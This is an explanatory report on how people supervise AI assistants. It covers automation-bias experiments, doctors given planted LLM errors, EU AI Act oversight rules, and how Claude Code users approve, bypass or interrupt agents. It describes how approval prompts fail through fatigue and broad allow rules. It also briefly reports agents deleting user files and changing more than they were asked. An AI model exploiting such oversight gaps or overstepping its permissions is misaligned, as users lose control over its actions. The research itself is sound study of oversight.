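In the first admissions experiment, a participant who knew the true averages and still bet on herself would have expected $1.38 instead of $1.78, so deciding would have to be worth at least 40 cents to her. But participants didn't know the averages. One who thought her own forecasts would earn $2 might have bet on herself without placing any intrinsic value on deciding, so we can't tell from the choice alone whether a participant valued deciding for its own sake.

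In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) developed an experimental method to separate the value people place on the right to decide from the benefits it brings them. They found that a large majority of participants valued the right beyond those benefits. Freundt, Herz and Kopp used a different method in *Choosing (not) to choose* and also found that a majority valued choosing for its own sake. However, a substantial minority were averse to choosing and would give something up to have someone else do it.

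That minority matters for the design of assistants because most people value a permission prompt, but these users find it a chore they would pay to avoid.

### Trading control for better results

People who value control value it only up to a point. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) measured how people weigh control against results. The abstract gives a total of 841 participants, but the three reported samples add up to 631.

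In the first experiment, participants imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income through either an algorithm or a human expert. Each option had an expected return of 3% or 21%, and either let the participant refuse any transfer or moved the money automatically. Participants rated which they would choose on a scale from "definitely the expert" to "definitely the algorithm".

The second experiment gave people a real pound to invest, and the third asked them to imagine a dating service that would find them a match with 75% or 95% accuracy. This table shows how much of the variation in people's ratings each feature accounted for:

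| Experiment | Better results from the algorithm | Control over the algorithm | Better results from the human | Control over the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investing, imagined | 25.5% | 1.4% | 20.1% | 2.0% |
| Investing, real money | 24.8% | 0.5% | 21.4% | under 0.1% |
| Dating, imagined | 10.1% | 14.8% | 7.5% | 13.3% |

With real money, the effect of control was too small to distinguish from chance. For dating, control had a larger effect than accuracy. People showed no clear preference for the human or the algorithm when investing, and a slight preference for the human when dating.

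The size of these effects depends on the options the researchers offered. A return of 21% is seven times a return of 3%, and few people would give up that much for a veto. If the returns had been 9% and 10%, control might have mattered much more. The real stake was also only a pound, which participants had just received for the purpose. Someone could let an algorithm invest that pound and still want to approve every transfer from her savings.

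An investor mostly wants a profit and doesn't much care who chose the shares. Part of the point of dating is choosing the person yourself, and no accuracy score fully measures whether a match is good. Many of an assistant's tasks mix the two. Helen may only care that a delivery confirmation gives the right time, but want a letter to an old client to be her own.

### Mistake or preference

Dietvorst and colleagues wrote in the subtitle of their first paper that people "erroneously" avoid algorithms. The word seems fair for many of their participants, who were trying to earn a bonus and had watched the model do better, but drew the wrong conclusion from its errors. If someone keeps a decision for herself because she overrates her judgment, her choice doesn't serve her goals, and accurate information should help her.

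Someone who gives up money to keep control isn't necessarily making a mistake. A man who spends a week planning a holiday that an agent could plan in a minute may enjoy the planning, or may want the holiday to be his own idea. Economists don't usually call it an error when people pay for things they enjoy, and deciding isn't obviously an exception.

Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf's result gives this view some support, since their participants kept decisions even after learning that the agents did better. Ignorance of the agents' performance therefore can't explain their choice, but overconfidence still could. A participant who knows that the AI makes better hiring decisions on average may still feel sure of her own judgment about the candidate in front of her.

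A better test is whether Helen would make the same choice once she understood its drawbacks. An assistant could tell her how long reading every draft would take and show her what kinds of errors she would be likely to catch. If she still wanted to approve everything, it would be hard to call her rule a mistake.

She would need to know what her control achieves as well as what she gives up to have it. The people who could move a forecast by two percentiles could do very little to change its accuracy. If they liked having a say anyway, they were entitled to that preference. If they thought it protected them from the model's errors, they were mistaken, and a company that offered such a feature to get people to use its product would be taking advantage of the mistake. The same is true of an approval button that a user trusts to keep her safe but never has time to use properly.

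It also matters who is affected. Helen can reasonably accept slower emails because she likes to sign them off herself. But when admissions officers or doctors insist on using their own judgment, applicants and patients suffer from their mistakes. Their enjoyment of deciding shouldn't count for much against that harm, though they may have other good reasons to stay involved, such as being answerable for the result.

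Researchers who try to reduce algorithm aversion don't always make these distinctions. Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, combined 32 experiments on reducing it and found a modest overall effect of 0.23. Changing the setting in which people use the algorithm worked best, with an effect of 0.55. One of the approaches they consider most promising is telling people how many others found the algorithm useful. This helps someone who underrates the algorithm, but it doesn't address the reasons of someone who knows how good it is and wants to choose for herself. If it persuades her anyway, it has probably not made her better off.

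These experiments may also understate how readily people will delegate to agents. In both of Dietvorst and colleagues' forecasting studies, participants who bet on the model still had to enter their own forecasts, so delegating saved them no work. Saving work is much of the appeal of an AI agent, and it could easily outweigh a moderate wish to decide. The bettors could choose only whose forecasts would count, whereas Helen could keep the right to decide about every email and still skip the work of deciding.

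## Why people stop checking

People who insist on keeping the final say often stop using it, as Helen did within two weeks. Psychologists saw the same behavior in people using cockpit automation long before AI agents existed. They call it automation bias, which means accepting an automated system's output, or its silence, instead of checking.

It leads to two kinds of error. A person makes an error of commission when she acts on a wrong recommendation, as Helen did when she approved the email with last year's price. She makes an error of omission when she misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, as Helen would have if she had stopped reading her inbox and the assistant had overlooked a client's message about a nut allergy.

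### The simulated flights

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick ran some of the early experiments on automation bias in the 1990s, and published the main results in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes one in which 80 students each flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to stay on a moving target, and pressed buttons whenever a gauge entered its red zone or they passed a waypoint on a map. Half of them also had a monitoring aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. The researchers warned them that the aid could be wrong, but told them the map and gauges were always accurate.

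Each student faced 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction about six others. Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3% of them. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although the map or gauges contradicted them.

Students who had the aid still did better, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those who didn't. They followed it even though they underestimated its accuracy. On average they thought it was right a little over 80% of the time, when the true figure was 94%.

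Aviation Today (2000) describes a related experiment in which a warning display falsely reported an engine fire to pilots on a simulated flight. The researchers had reminded them that five other indicators could confirm a fire, but nearly all the pilots shut down an engine. Like Helen, they had a stricter rule than they followed. On a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs, it would be safer to leave the engine running.

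*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) gave the field two terms it still uses. Misuse is relying on automation so much that people make biased decisions or fail to monitor it. Disuse is neglecting automation that would help. Algorithm aversion is a form of disuse, while automation bias leads to misuse.

### Doctors with flawed AI advice

More recent experiments have tested whether doctors catch language models' mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 doctors in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted serious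 errors in three of the six recommendations.

Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. The first group's first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. These averages understate the effect of the errors, because half of the second group's advice was sound. If the sound advice worked equally well for both groups, the second group was right in about 62% of the cases with planted errors. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

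Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, did compare people's answers with and without AI. They asked 623 members of the public whether moles in photographs were cancerous. Instead of planting errors, they selected the images so that an AI classifier was right about ten of each person's twelve and wrong about two. People were wrong 30.3% of the time by themselves and 24.2% of the time with AI. Some saw only the classifier's prediction and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. This table shows how many percentage points their accuracy changed by:

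| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map of the image | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Language model's explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The language model's explanations made people follow the AI more, whether or not it was right. People still gained 7.7 points from them overall, because the AI was right five times out of six. On these figures, the explanations would have brought no overall gain if the AI had been right only about 61% of the time.

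Xu and colleagues also gave 153 primary care doctors a harder task, naming the skin disease in a photograph. Wrong AI predictions barely affected the doctors, but their first answer without AI was right only 11.5% of the time, so they had few correct answers to lose. The 320 medical students who did the same task deferred to the AI more than the doctors did, which is better evidence for the value of expertise.

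Wrong suggestions can mislead even specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

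Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied the AI's natural errors. Forty-six dermatology physicians first answered questions by themselves. They then saw an AI's answer with its sources, rated whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own answers. Their error rate fell from 29.2% to 17.4%. The AI led them to correct 110 wrong answers and abandon 23 right ones.

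In 48 cases, a doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong. The doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where none of the sources seemed to support the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did. These numbers are small, and the cases with misleading sources may also have been harder. But these doctors did examine the sources and came away more convinced of a wrong answer, so getting people to check is only part of the problem.

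Some of what researchers call automation bias may be the influence of advice in general, whether it comes from a machine or a person. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which all the advice came from humans but some was labeled as coming from AI. Wrong advice lowered people's accuracy under either label.

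### Five causes

People stop checking partly because errors are often rare. Someone who has seen an assistant get many things right reasonably expects it to be right again, and gets little practice at spotting mistakes. In 1995, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to notice that its navigation system had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because the doctors in Pakistan followed wrong advice even though half of their cases contained errors.

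Habituation is a weakening response to something that keeps recurring. It differs from a justified belief that errors are rare, because a person can stop noticing a prompt without changing her mind about the risk. By her fortieth prompt, Helen may have been clicking the familiar button without noticing the prompt. An experiment with six cases is too short to show much about habituation. Skitka did find that adding the word "Verify" to every instruction from the monitoring aid had no effect on errors, as we would expect if people quickly learned to ignore it. But they may also have read the word and decided not to check.

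Time pressure leaves people less room to check AI advice, but it may not make them follow wrong advice more often. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples with an AI's help. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), they abandoned a correct judgment because of wrong AI advice. Time pressure barely changed that rate, though it seemed to make the resulting estimates less accurate. The study had too little data for a proper statistical test, so the finding is only suggestive.

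Checking also takes effort, which many people use an assistant to avoid. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. A user can easily compare a price in an email with a price list, but it is much harder to tell whether an assistant has summarised a long correspondence fairly. The user may therefore be most tempted to trust the assistant with the summary.

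Finally, an aid can make people feel less responsible. Students in Skitka's experiment who agreed that the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds. They answered after the flights, so some may have been describing what they had just done instead of why they did it. Skitka also compares working with an automated aid to working in a group, where people tend to make less effort than they would alone. Similarly, with a permission prompt, the assistant's developer may count on Helen to catch mistakes while she counts on the assistant not to make them.

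### When checking pays

So far, not checking looks like a failing. But reading every prompt takes time, and for some prompts the time is worth more than the protection. Checking one pays the user when

p × d × L > r

where p is the chance that the action is bad, d is the chance that she would spot the problem if she looked, L is what she would lose if it went ahead, and r is the time it takes to read the prompt. We can measure the loss in time as well, by asking how long it would take to put things right.

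Suppose one action in a thousand is bad (p = 0.001), she would catch nine in ten of the bad ones (d = 0.9), and reading a prompt takes ten seconds. If a bad action would cost her two hours, or 7,200 seconds, checking is worth

0.001 × 0.9 × 7,200 ≈ 6.5 seconds

This is less than the ten seconds it takes to read the prompt, so she is sensible to skip it. If a bad action would lose her ten hours, checking is worth about 32 seconds and she should read the prompt. The break-even point is a loss of about three hours.

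The result is very sensitive to d, the share of bad actions she would spot. In Chanda and colleagues' study, doctors kept their right answer about 35% of the time when a source seemed to support the AI's wrong one. If she spotted only 35% of bad actions, checking for one that would lose her ten hours would be worth less than 13 seconds of her time. So when a prompt is unclear, people have less reason to read it and are more likely to miss the problem if they do.

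Helen's drafts take a minute each to read. If one in forty is bad and she would catch nine in ten of those, reading them is worthwhile whenever a bad email would be worse for her than losing about 44 minutes. Catering an event at last year's price could easily be worse than that. On these assumptions, she should have read the emails that mentioned money, though perhaps not the delivery confirmations.

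But Helen didn't know how often the assistant made mistakes. An assistant that gets one draft in forty wrong will still produce twenty good ones in a row about 60% of the time, so a good start is weak evidence that it is safe to stop checking. Helen's evidence was even weaker, because she hadn't opened the drafts and knew only that no client had complained yet.

People may skip checks because little is at stake, not because they trust the assistant or are biased. A user who thinks poorly of her assistant can still approve a file rename without reading the prompt, because she would lose little if it went wrong. Another user may trust hers a great deal and still read every bank transfer. To show that someone is biased, we would need evidence that she skips checks that are worth making by her own standards.

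The early experiments provide some evidence of this kind, but it isn't decisive. Skitka's students thought the aid gave wrong instructions nearly a fifth of the time, and they could have checked most of them at a glance. But they were taking part for course credit, and nobody's life depended on the flight. The pilots provide stronger evidence because they acted against a standard they themselves endorsed. Their engine fire was also simulated, though, and they might have been more careful in a real aircraft.

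The calculation also counts only the user's losses. If her assistant sends a client the wrong allergy information, the client suffers most. When L is small for the user but large for someone else, skipping the check can be sensible for her and still be wrong. The calculation also treats one loss of ten hours as equal to ten losses of one hour, which is a poor assumption if a single large loss could ruin her.

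### Reluctant to delegate, then reluctant to check

The same person can resist handing over a task and then neglect to supervise it. The two behaviors are responses to different decisions, though they seem contradictory if we think of trust as a single quantity that is too low or too high.

A person usually decides only once whether to delegate, and she gives it some thought. She considers what could go wrong, remembers any mistakes she has seen, and may want to make the decision herself. After she delegates, she faces many small choices about whether to check. Each check is certain to take time and will probably find nothing. By skipping checks one at a time, she can give up all the protection they provide without ever deciding to.

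Someone who approves emails unread also sees almost none of the system's mistakes, whereas the people in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments saw every error in the model's practice forecasts. Her confidence can grow until a client writes to her about a mistake, and she may then want control over everything again. Helen's anger fits this pattern, although one episode can't establish it.

People can rely heavily on a system even while they have a low opinion of it. The students in Skitka's study underrated their aid but followed it anyway.

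### What reduces over-reliance

Telling people to check does not seem to help much. In a second experiment, Skitka had 144 students fly the simulator alone or in pairs. Telling them they must verify the aid's instructions did not reliably improve their performance, and neither did adding a second crew member. Training them about automation bias reduced commission errors to an average of 2.6 out of six, compared with 3.8 with ordinary training. It did not reduce omission errors, perhaps because it is easier to question an instruction on the screen than to remember to look for a problem the aid hasn't flagged.

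Explanations do not reliably solve the problem either. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) notes that almost every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, but does not necessarily help them tell good advice from bad. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier research that found explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking the answer easier than doing the task alone. A prompt that showed Helen the price in the email beside the price on her current list would make checking easier, but a paragraph on why the draft was appropriate would not.

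Another approach is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, and *Trusting the Tool* reports that it reduces over-reliance. Xu and colleagues compared people who judged each image first with people who saw the AI's suggestion first. Among doctors who received language-model explanations, the share who were right only when the AI was right was 19 percentage points higher if they saw the AI's suggestion first. But the order made no difference to final accuracy overall. Committing first is also not enough by itself, since the doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study had all done so.

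*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that cognitive forcing designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A developer who chose features by user ratings would probably drop the ones that worked best. Cognitive forcing also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't.

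That doesn't prove the users wrong. A doctor has to form her own view of a patient anyway, so writing it down first adds little work. If Helen had to write each reply before seeing the assistant's draft, she would have no use for the assistant. A lighter version might ask her to enter the price she wants to charge before showing her any email that contains a price.

Directing people's attention to the cases that need it may be more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial in which 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a rating and a coloured traffic light based on the average judgment of three language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points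 higher than the others, although the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. Because they saw the benchmark accuracy and the ratings together, we can't tell which one helped.

The calculation shows why a traffic-light warning could work. If a red light meant that the chance of a bad action was 5% instead of 0.1%, a ten-second check would be worthwhile if a bad action would waste more than about four minutes. But people might stop reading anything marked green. They would then miss any error that the rating models also missed, and so would be over-relying on the traffic light too.

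### Automation bias in EU law

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, explicitly mentions automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the amended text, providers of high-risk AI systems must enable the people who oversee them to remain aware of this tendency, to disregard or reverse the output, and to stop the system. An assistant that writes a caterer's emails would probably not count as high-risk, but one that screens job applicants would.

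These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them after delays in preparing technical standards. According to Leaseurope, a federation of leasing associations, the rules will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to those embedded in products from 2 August 2028.

*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, notes that a requirement to be aware of automation bias is hard to enforce, and argues that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Skitka's results support part of this criticism, since making people aware of the bias reduced one kind of error but had no effect on the other.

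When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, Article 14 generally also requires at least two competent people to verify the identification separately before anyone acts on it. Skitka's finding that a second crew member didn't help is at most weak evidence against this rule, because her pairs watched the same screen together and the co-pilot also had multiplication problems to do. Two people who must each reach a verdict separately have less opportunity to leave the checking to each other.

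## How users supervise coding agents in practice

Most experiments on automation bias put people in artificial settings. Coding agents, which write software and run commands on a programmer's computer, leave records of how people supervise AI in their daily work. The best documented agent is Anthropic's Claude Code. Its users approve nearly every request it makes, as Helen did, but they also interrupt it and send back many of its plans.

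### Approving, pre-approving and bypassing

In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent can read files freely but asks for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. An example prompt in Anthropic's documentation shows a short description ("Run the test suite") and the command (`npm test`). The user can approve the command once, approve it and stop the agent from asking about similar commands, approve it and switch to automatic review, or refuse.

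If she chooses not to be asked again, she creates a standing rule, which permits a whole class of actions in advance. For commands like this one, the rule also applies to her future sessions on the same project. Users can also write such rules themselves, as participants did in the experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). In Claude Code, a rule can allow an action, forbid it, or require the agent to ask first. If several rules apply, the strictest takes precedence.

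She can also change how much the agent asks about everything by switching modes. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six:

| Mode | What the agent can do without asking |
|---|---|
| Manual | Read files |
| Accept edits | Read and edit files, and run common file commands |
| Plan | Read files and research the task, then propose a plan |
| Auto | Everything, subject to checks by a second AI model |
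| Don't ask | Only what the user has approved in advance |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything, with no checks |

Rules that forbid an action still apply in bypass mode, but few other restrictions do. Anthropic recommends this mode only for isolated environments, where the agent can't damage anything important.

Until August 2026, new Claude Code sessions started in manual mode unless the user had chosen otherwise. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that auto mode would become the default for individual and team subscribers, and Anthropic has since extended the change to its other plans. Most published figures come from before the change, when users who disliked the prompts had to opt out of them.

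### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. People who had used it fewer than 50 times let the agent run without any manual approval (full auto-approval) in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They interrupted about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions' experience. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it, and the median turn took about 45 seconds.

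Anthropic concludes that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users approve each action, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but part of the increase in interruptions may come from turning off approval prompts. Users who approve each action can stop the agent by refusing a prompt, but without prompts they can stop it only by interrupting. Experienced users could therefore interrupt more without paying any more attention. Anthropic also acknowledges that they may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.

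The comparison is between people with different amounts of experience, and they may have differed from the start. It included only people who had signed up since 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication in February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may always have wanted a more independent agent. If less enthusiastic people stopped using the agent early, the average would rise with experience even if nobody changed their mind.

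Many interruptions also had little to do with catching mistakes. The most common reason, accounting for 32%, was to give the agent missing technical context or correct it. But 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 14% because the user had received enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. That could be reasonable if most turns are short and go well.

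### How often the agent stops to ask

The agent can also stop on its own. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and that on complex tasks it asked more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 11% of the time to get approval or confirmation before acting.

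Independent records differ from Anthropic's. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. These developers may not be typical, and the two teams may have counted questions differently. The disagreement matters because Anthropic presents the agent's own stops as an important kind of oversight. If those stops are as rare as *SWE-chat* found, users have to notice most problems themselves.

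Baumann and colleagues used a language model to classify users' messages and found that about 46% corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after it had finished a turn. With interruptions included, users objected in about half of all turns, even in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code. Counting interruptions alone therefore understates how closely people supervise agents, although an objection at the end of a turn comes after the agent has acted.

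### What a 97% approval rate means

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August, the figure was 97%. The company attributes much of this to approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The approval rate alone can't establish that, because a careful user would also approve nearly everything. If Helen had read all forty drafts and refused only the one with the wrong price, she would have approved 97.5% of them. The rise from 93% to 97% could mean that users became less careful or that the agent made fewer bad requests. Standing rules should have lowered the rate, since they remove routine prompts and leave the ones more likely to deserve a refusal.

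Many people avoid approval prompts altogether. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Nearly half of the people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule letting some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were extremely broad. For instance, a rule that allows any Python command also allows Python programs that delete files or send them elsewhere.

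Users may create an "Always Allow" rule to stop interruptions, rather than because they have decided the agent should have more independence. In a small study in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts, and only 3 read prompts carefully. Someone who uses it this way approves future commands without having considered them.

### The planted command

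To test whether people would catch a dangerous request, Anthropic had a research vendor pay 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. Just 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, a far smaller share than Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked.

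About 17% of testers refused a planted dangerous command when it came early in a session, and about 5% refused when it came after 50 or more prompts. We would expect this difference if approving many harmless requests makes people less attentive. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have approved requests more quickly from the start. Fatigue that builds up during a session can't explain why about 83% approved the command early on, although some testers may have already developed a habit of approving requests in their own work.

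The testers also had little reason to check commands carefully, because they worked in an environment built for the study and a destructive command couldn't damage anything of their own. Even a ten-second check might not have been worth the time. They knew someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful, but they didn't know what the study measured and may have concentrated on finishing the coding work.

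Anthropic published the result to support replacing manual approval with its own automated reviewer. The company had an interest in human reviewers doing badly on the test, and it chose the commands and the setting, though that doesn't make the count wrong. The study is good evidence that people often approve prompts without taking in what they contain, but much weaker evidence of how often programmers would miss a threat to their own work.

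The 13.6% also depends on how many testers read the prompt and how many of those readers recognised the danger. It could mean that only about 15% of testers read the prompt and nine in ten of them recognised the danger, or that everyone read it and most failed to understand it. Asking less often might help people who have stopped reading, but would do little for people who can't tell what a command does.

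*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the permission prompt was uninformative. Some reports fell into both groups. In one case, the agent asked to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. Reading that prompt carefully would not have helped unless the user also opened the file.

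These reports don't show how often supervision fails, because people post about disasters and not about the thousands of sessions that went well. The agent and the software around it also contributed to more of the reported disasters than lapses in user review did. In one case, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory instead, because "~" is also shorthand for that directory.

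### Why developers say they approve

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

Some users found the number of permission requests unmanageable. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of a fast assistant. Another was concerned about permissions at first but stopped caring after many similar requests. A third, with three hours to deliver a piece of work, skipped reading altogether and tested the result afterwards.

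Yet most respondents checked some requests more closely than others. About 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain greater privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. 62% also said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. This resembles the sensible kind of selective checking, in which people save their attention for the actions that could do them the most harm.

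Salerno and colleagues relied on what people remembered and chose to report, so their findings don't show how well users supervise their agents. A respondent may sincerely believe that she would notice a dangerous command when she wouldn't. The planted command belonged to the category that most respondents said they checked more closely. The testers were different people with less at stake, so the test doesn't contradict the self-reports, but it is a reason to give them less weight.

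In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents. They also found that developers who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily review its actions carefully. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. That difference could easily be due to chance.

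Some of a coding agent's actions leave no trace in the code it writes. For example, an agent can send a file of passwords to a stranger and still produce a flawless program. A programmer might still reasonably see code review as the more important check, because it catches problems before the software reaches anyone else.

### Trust, fatigue and watching

These records have three common interpretations. Users may have come to trust the agent, grown tired of approving its actions, or moved from approving each step to watching the agent and intervening.

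Growing trust would explain why full auto-approval gradually becomes more common as users gain experience. Some of that trust seems justified. Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 32% said they supervised an agent less closely once it had proved reliable.

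But many people approve requests from agents they don't particularly trust. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 62% of developers were very or extremely concerned about agents running unsafe commands. Among respondents who knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long respondents had used agents. If approvals mainly expressed trust, we would expect developers who knew of problems to approve less readily.

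Fatigue would explain why users refuse less often after 50 prompts, complain about constant clicking and choose "Always Allow" to dismiss requests. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe the same problem at Cursor, another maker of coding agents, although their company sells an automated reviewer as the solution. Fatigue does not explain why experienced users interrupt more, since a tired user would presumably interrupt less. Salerno and colleagues warn developers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because users may be approving out of fatigue.

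The increase in interruptions supports the idea that people now watch agents and intervene, as do the objections that Baumann and colleagues found in about half of all turns. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, and 69% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents interrupted, redirected or stopped agents.

There is less evidence that watching agents makes up for the checks people skip. Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave agents more autonomy were more likely to approve actions without close review, but no more likely to use other safeguards. Only 20% of developers logged or audited what agents did. Users also don't always watch closely, and 40% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents sometimes let an agent run with little active monitoring.

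Watching also works only if the user can still fix the problem when she sees it. In the incidents Zhong and colleagues studied, users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the cases where the timing was known, but the harm was unrecoverable in 40% of the cases where the outcome was known. These incidents came from public reports, which probably over-represent permanent losses.

Programmers can supervise this way more easily than most users because they can test code and restore an earlier version if it is wrong. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible, and gave emailing a customer as an example. Helen's assistant mostly emails clients, so if she stopped approving drafts and watched her outbox instead, she would see the wrong price only after the email had reached her client.

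All three interpretations are probably right about some users and some actions. Fatigue or habit best explains why users readily approve single commands, while the idea that they are watching the agent better explains why they interrupt it. Trust probably accounts for part of the move to auto-approval, but the records can't show how much.

### Why people reject plans

The company that reported a 97% approval rate for permission prompts also found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented. None of the three interpretations predicts this on its own. Users who trusted the agent completely, or who had stopped reading anything it showed them, would accept its plans too.

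The two rates measure different things, however. A user usually sees a plan because she has put the agent in plan mode, so she has already decided to review it. The option to reject is labelled "No, keep planning" and lets her tell the agent what to change, so many of the 39% were probably requests for a revision, not refusals of something dangerous. Sending back a plan is also a normal part of working out what to build, whereas refusing a command can stop the work.

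Even so, the rejections show that people will read a request and disagree with it when they have good reason to. A plan describes the work before it starts, and users can judge it against what they want the program to do, even when they don't know what a long command does. Plans are also much rarer than permission prompts, so fatigue is less likely to build up.

This matches developers' reasons for stepping in. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 51% because it had changed more than they asked. Only 34% intervened because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Developers seem to care more about controlling what the agent is trying to do than about approving each step.

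Part of the conflict between what people say and what they do may come from the kind of question they have in mind. Someone who says in a survey that an agent should ask before acting may be imagining questions about her goals, and then have to approve file operations instead. She can consistently want the first kind of question and be bored by the second.

Even if users approved plans, the smaller checks would still be necessary, because an agent can carry out a good plan badly. Helen would probably have corrected her assistant if it had begun the week by proposing to confirm every booking at last year's prices. But reviewing the plan would not have caught the mistake if the assistant had proposed to use her current prices and then copied an old one into a single email.

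## Rules that users set in advance

Helen could avoid both unread prompts and plan reviews by settling some questions in advance. A standing rule lets the user decide once, when she is calm and nobody is waiting for a reply, so the agent doesn't need to interrupt her about it.

Helen's first instruction was already a standing rule, but it was an "ask" rule, so it left all forty decisions for later. When researchers invite people to write rules, most also write "ask" rules.

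### A simulated day with an agent

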